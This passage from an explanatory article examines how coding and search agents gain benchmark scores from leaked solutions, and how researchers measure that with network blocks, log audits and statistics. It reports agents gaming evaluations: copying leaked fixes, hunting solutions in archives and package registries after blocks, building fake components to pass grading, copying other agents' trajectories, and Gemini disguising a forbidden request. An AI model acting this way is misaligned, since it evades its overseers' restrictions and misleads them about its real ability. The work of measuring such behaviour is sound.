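Cursor blocked access to the web and the project's history together, so its scores don't show how much each contributed. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) changed only the history. They found that the files for many SWE-bench Multilingual tasks included commits made after the task's starting point, some of which contained the reference fix. Task descriptions sometimes gave the number of the relevant pull request (a proposed change to the project), and an agent could use that number to find the fix.

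They ran eight models on 300 tasks in the same scaffold, OpenClaw, before and after removing the later commits. Their standard set-up also blocks the external network, so agents couldn't download the missing fix. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. None of the eight scored higher after the removal. If the commits had made no difference, each score would have been about equally likely to rise or fall, and the chance of none rising would have been about 1 in 256.

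The results for individual models are less certain, because each score comes from a single run and the paper reports only net changes. Opus 4.7's 8.0-point drop is a net loss of 24 of the 300 tasks. By McNemar's test, this is significant at the 5% level unless about 150 or more tasks switched between pass and fail, which is unlikely. Qwen's 2.0-point drop is a net loss of six tasks, which would be significant only if six tasks switched from pass to fail and none switched the other way.

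### Search agents and leaked answers

For agents that answer questions by searching the web, turning search off removes both leaked answers and ordinary information. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tried to separate the two. They tested an agent called Tongyi Deep Research on six sets of medical questions, with search on and off. They used a language model to find questions where the agent had opened a page containing both the exact question and its answer. People who checked the model's results confirmed about 95% of the cases it flagged on one set. On a sample from another set, they confirmed every flagged case but found that the model had missed about a sixth of the real ones.

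| Question set | Questions | Accuracy, search off | Accuracy, search on | Questions with a leaked answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 89.0% | 91.3% | 34 |
| MMLU (medical) | 544 | 92.0% | 94.9% | 42 |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 72.5% | 87.3% | 507 |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 28.5% | 40.6% | 23 |
| HLE-149 | 149 | 15.4% | 24.8% | 3 |
| Medbullets | 298 | 73.2% | 76.2% | 9 |

On MedXpertQA, search raised accuracy by 12 points, but the agent found a leaked answer for fewer than 1% of the questions. The detected leaks can therefore explain less than one point of the gain. Most of the rest probably came from legitimate research, although the detector may have missed some leaks. An investigator who attributed the whole gain to leaked answers would overstate their effect by a factor of more than ten.

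Leaks mattered more on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The agent correctly answered about 95% of the questions with leaked answers and about 85% of the others. If the two groups are equally hard, leaks added about 2.5 points to the overall score, only a sixth of the 15-point gain from search.

Wang and colleagues conclude that leaks can inflate scores by up to 4%, based on HLE-149, a set of biology and chemistry questions. That figure matches the difference between the agent's accuracy on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its accuracy after excluding questions where a benchmark or exam site appeared in its search results (20.8%). But the agent found leaked answers for only three questions, and getting all three wrong would have lowered its score by only 2 points. The rest of the difference may be because the excluded questions were easier. On MedQA and MedMCQA,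 the agent's accuracy rose when such questions were excluded, so the same comparison would imply that leaks lowered its scores.

Comparing the agent's answers just before and after it found a leak avoids the problem of unequal questions. On MedQA, the agent's provisional answer was correct 8% of the time at the turn when it retrieved a leaked answer and 90% at the next turn. The 8% is misleadingly low because the researchers counted turns without an answer as wrong, but such a large jump in a single turn is still good evidence that the agent used the leaked answers. Scale AI's earlier rerun without Hugging Face also used each question as its own control, but it tested whether agents needed the leaked material.

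### What else a block changes

Coding agents also lose legitimate help when an investigator blocks the web. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* acknowledges that some task descriptions link to web pages and images that agents can no longer open. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, report similar problems at the AI company Poolside. Blocking GitHub interfered with installing the software that some tasks need, and programmers have good reasons to read a library's source code there. One task required a YouTube video, so agents could not complete it without the web.

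A more selective block requires someone to decide which pages give away the solution. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) found this difficult in *ProgramBench*, where they asked agents to rebuild existing programs from scratch. They gave four models internet access but told them not to look up the original source code, and nine AI judges reviewed each run. For the three stronger models, a majority of the judges found cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks, but the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of tasks.

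In one disputed run, an agent read the source code of libraries that the original program used, but not of the program itself. Five judges called this cheating and four did not. In another, an agent read the program's public documentation, and the judges split four to five. The researchers decided to block the internet entirely.

Partial blocks also leave agents other ways to find solutions. After Poolside blocked GitHub, its agents looked for solutions in web archives, on another code-hosting site and in package registries. One agent tried to download an older release of the library it was repairing, to see how the broken function used to work. *ProgramBench* likewise reports that agents obtained a program's source through a package manager instead of GitHub. Cursor's strict environment allowed access to package registries, so some of Opus 4.8's passes there may still have come from retrieved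 code. If so, it could have achieved fewer than 74% of its retrieved successes alone.

Agents may also respond to a block by finding new ways to pass. In Dan and colleagues' tests, some agents that couldn't download a software component built a fake one outside the code they submitted. These runs passed when the researchers graded them in the agent's own environment but failed in a clean one. Grading only in the agent's environment would have counted them as passes and made the fall in performance look smaller. In one run, Gemini disguised a forbidden request as traffic to the model's own server, but the block still stopped it.

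A network block doesn't stop agents from copying files on the same machine. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write software documentation, reports that 31% of runs in an earlier version retrieved the original project's pull request, even though the researchers had hidden the project's identity. In another 6% of runs, the agent copied from trajectories that other agents had left on the same computer. The log audits described earlier did not report this kind of copying between agents. To prevent both the retrieval and the copying, *DoGBench* now blocks the web and gives each run a fresh environment.

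Blocking access can't remove what a model remembers. *ProgramBench* tried to make memory less useful by requiring agents to write in a different programming language from the original. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored lower under this rule, but the three GPT models scored about 4% higher. The rule can't isolate the effect of memory, because a model can translate a program it remembers, and some models may work better in the new language.

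Another approach compares benchmark tasks with similar tasks outside the benchmark. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) matched SWE-bench Verified tasks with other bug fixes from the same projects. They gave GPT-4.1 only the project's name and a description of each bug, without tools, and asked it to guess which files the fix had changed. Its three guesses included a correct file for 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the others. With only 100 pairs, the true difference could lie anywhere from −3 to +23 points, so the ten-point gap was inconclusive. The model may also have seen the other fixes in training, which would make the effect of memory look smaller.

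### When scores don't fall

An agent that often finds the answers online can score almost as well without search. Wang and colleagues ran Google's Gemini Deep Research on 100 MedQA questions. For 60 of them, it visited a page with the question and its answer. Its accuracy was 99% with search and 97% without, so leaked answers could barely raise its score. Neither the scores nor the web addresses and summaries that Gemini provides show whether it used those answers.

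Gains and losses can also cancel out. If blocking access makes an agent fail ten tasks whose solutions it had copied, but pass ten others because misleading pages no longer distract it, its score stays the same. Reporting how many tasks changed in each direction would show these changes, though ordinary variation between runs could produce the same counts.

Logs can provide an upper limit on the fall in performance before anyone runs the experiment. Dan and colleagues found that, of 642 Claude Opus 5 runs with network access, 32 contacted code-hosting sites and 25 downloaded the task's own repository. Losing those downloads could therefore lower the pass rate by at most 25/642, or 3.9 percentage points. The fall would be smaller if some of those 25 runs failed despite the download or would have passed without it.

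For models that hardly ever look for solutions, the limit is close to zero. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) describes an audit of 24,000 runs by base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions or act as agents. The models tried to use the network in only 0.6% of the runs and seemed to be looking for a reference solution in only 0.07%. If blocking the network made no difference to these models, the logs would support the explanation that they weren't copying from the web. Gemini's logs rule that explanation out, or at least make it much less likely, because they show that it opened so many pages with answers.

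### From a group of tasks to one solution

A fall in performance across many tasks doesn't show which solutions were copied. On SWE-Bench Pro Verified, 186 passes became failures, but some of those tasks would have failed on a second attempt even with full access, and many of the passes that remained may have been copies.

Repeating a task many times puts bounds on how often access was necessary. Suppose B's true success rate on the username task is 8 in 10 with access and 3 in 10 without. In a set of ten runs that matches these rates, if all three runs that pass without access would also pass with it, the other five passes with access needed it. If two of those three would fail with access, seven of the eight passes with access needed it. The probability that access was necessary for a particular pass is therefore between 5/8 and 7/8, or about 63% and 88%. If the success rates were estimated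 from only ten runs per condition, sampling error would make the range wider.

This result concerns access in general, so it doesn't show that B copied A. B might have needed the maintainers' patch or Python's documentation instead. The investigator could block only A's page, but if the same fix appears on another site, B may use that copy and pass just as often.

For a claim that B copied A, it is more useful to measure how often B's code matches A's than how often B passes. Suppose A's page contains the odd comment about a stray newline from the earlier example, and the investigator runs B 50 times under each condition:

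| Condition | Runs that pass | Runs that contain A's comment |
|---|---|---|
| A's page available | 45 | 30 |
| A's page blocked | 44 | 0 |

The pass rate hardly changes, so B doesn't need the page. But the comment appears in 60% of the runs with the page and in none of the 50 runs without it, which shows that B often copies from the page when it can. Given those 50 runs, the comment's true rate without the page is probably below 6%. If B's original submission came from the same set-up and contains the comment, the chance that the comment is there because A's page was available is therefore at least about 90% ((0.60 − 0.06)/0.60), ignoring sampling error in the 60%. If the submission lacks the comment, B may still have copied the fix and left the comment out.
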